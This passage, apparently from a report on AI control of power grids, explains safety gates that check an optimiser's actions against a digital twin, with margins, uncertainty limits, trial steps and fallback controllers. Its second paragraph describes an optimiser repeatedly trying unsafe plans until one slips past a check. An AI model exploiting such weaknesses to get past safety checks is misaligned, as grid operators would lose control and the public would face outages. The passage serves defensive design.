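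An AI system that searches for the best action can make a digital twin's errors more harmful. If the twin overestimates how much power one line can carry, an optimiser looking for the cheapest plan will tend to use that line because it appears to have spare capacity. The twin's error on the chosen plans can then be large even if its average error is small.

Repeated attempts create the same problem. If the twin wrongly passes a share e of unsafe actions, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n unsafe actions passes is

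1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If a simulation check wrongly approves 1% of unsafe actions, an agent that tries 100 different unsafe actions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The design that looks for a new plan after each rejection could have this weakness. Sending the case to a person after a few rejections would limit the risk, as would a final check with a separate model that the optimiser cannot query.

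### Safety margins, trial steps and fallback controllers

The simplest protection is a safety margin. If the operator of the two lines used a limit of 90 MW instead of 100, the gate would still block any overload when the true limit was 92 MW. But it would also refuse a 95 MW load that the lines could carry if the records were correct.

A fixed margin is the same whether the prediction is good or poor. An uncertainty limit adjusts to the quality of the prediction:

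predicted value + k × σ ≤ limit

where σ is the typical size of the prediction error and k sets how cautious the gate is. With k at 2, a predicted load of 95 MW passes if the typical error is 2 MW, since 95 + 4 is below 100. It fails if the error is 4 MW. The weakness is that σ usually comes from past errors, so it may be much too small in conditions that the grid has not experienced before. Google's cooling system also ruled out actions when its confidence in them was low.

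A small trial step tests the prediction on the real equipment. In Xia's design, the gate adds the predicted rise to new voltage readings from customers' meters. If the result is within the limit, the solar units make half the requested change, or a quarter if half could be unsafe. The gate then compares the actual voltage rise with the prediction. If the twin predicted a rise of 0.2% and the meters show 0.4%, the gate stops and refers the request to a person.

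The table compares three versions of the check, first on unsafe requests with an error in the records, then on safe requests with correct records.

| | Ordinary check | With a 0.5% voltage margin | With meter readings and a trial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase | 42% | 13% | 12% |
| Unsafe requests approved, wrong line impedance | 24% | 0% | 10% |
| Unsafe requests approved, wrong inverter setting | 12% | 0% | 3% |
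| Safe requests refused, correct records | 3% | 51% | 22% |

The margin stopped at least as many unsafe requests as the trial step for two of the three errors, but it refused more than twice as many safe ones. A margin of 1% refused every safe request. These refusal rates are unusually high because Xia chose requests close to the limit. In ordinary operation, many requests would be further from the limit, so a margin would refuse fewer safe ones.

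Many of the remaining mistakes with wrong phases followed a quarter step, when the difference between the real and predicted rise was hard to tell from meter error. A larger step gives a clearer result but carries more risk if the twin is wrong. A solar unit can raise its output by a quarter, but some actions, such as opening a switch, cannot be done in part.

A fallback controller takes over when the AI's proposal fails the check or the twin stops working. In Shamseldein's simulations, falling back to the conventional controller keeps performance from falling below that of today's standard equipment. The fallback helps only when the gate detects the problem. If the twin misses an oscillation, the gate approves the action and the fallback does not start.

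The fallback also has to work from whatever state the AI leaves the grid in. If the AI has used nearly all the spare generation to cut costs and a power plant then fails, the conventional controller may have too little left to restore the frequency. The gate can prevent this by requiring each action to leave enough spare generation for the fallback, just as the N-1 rule requires enough spare capacity for the loss of a line.
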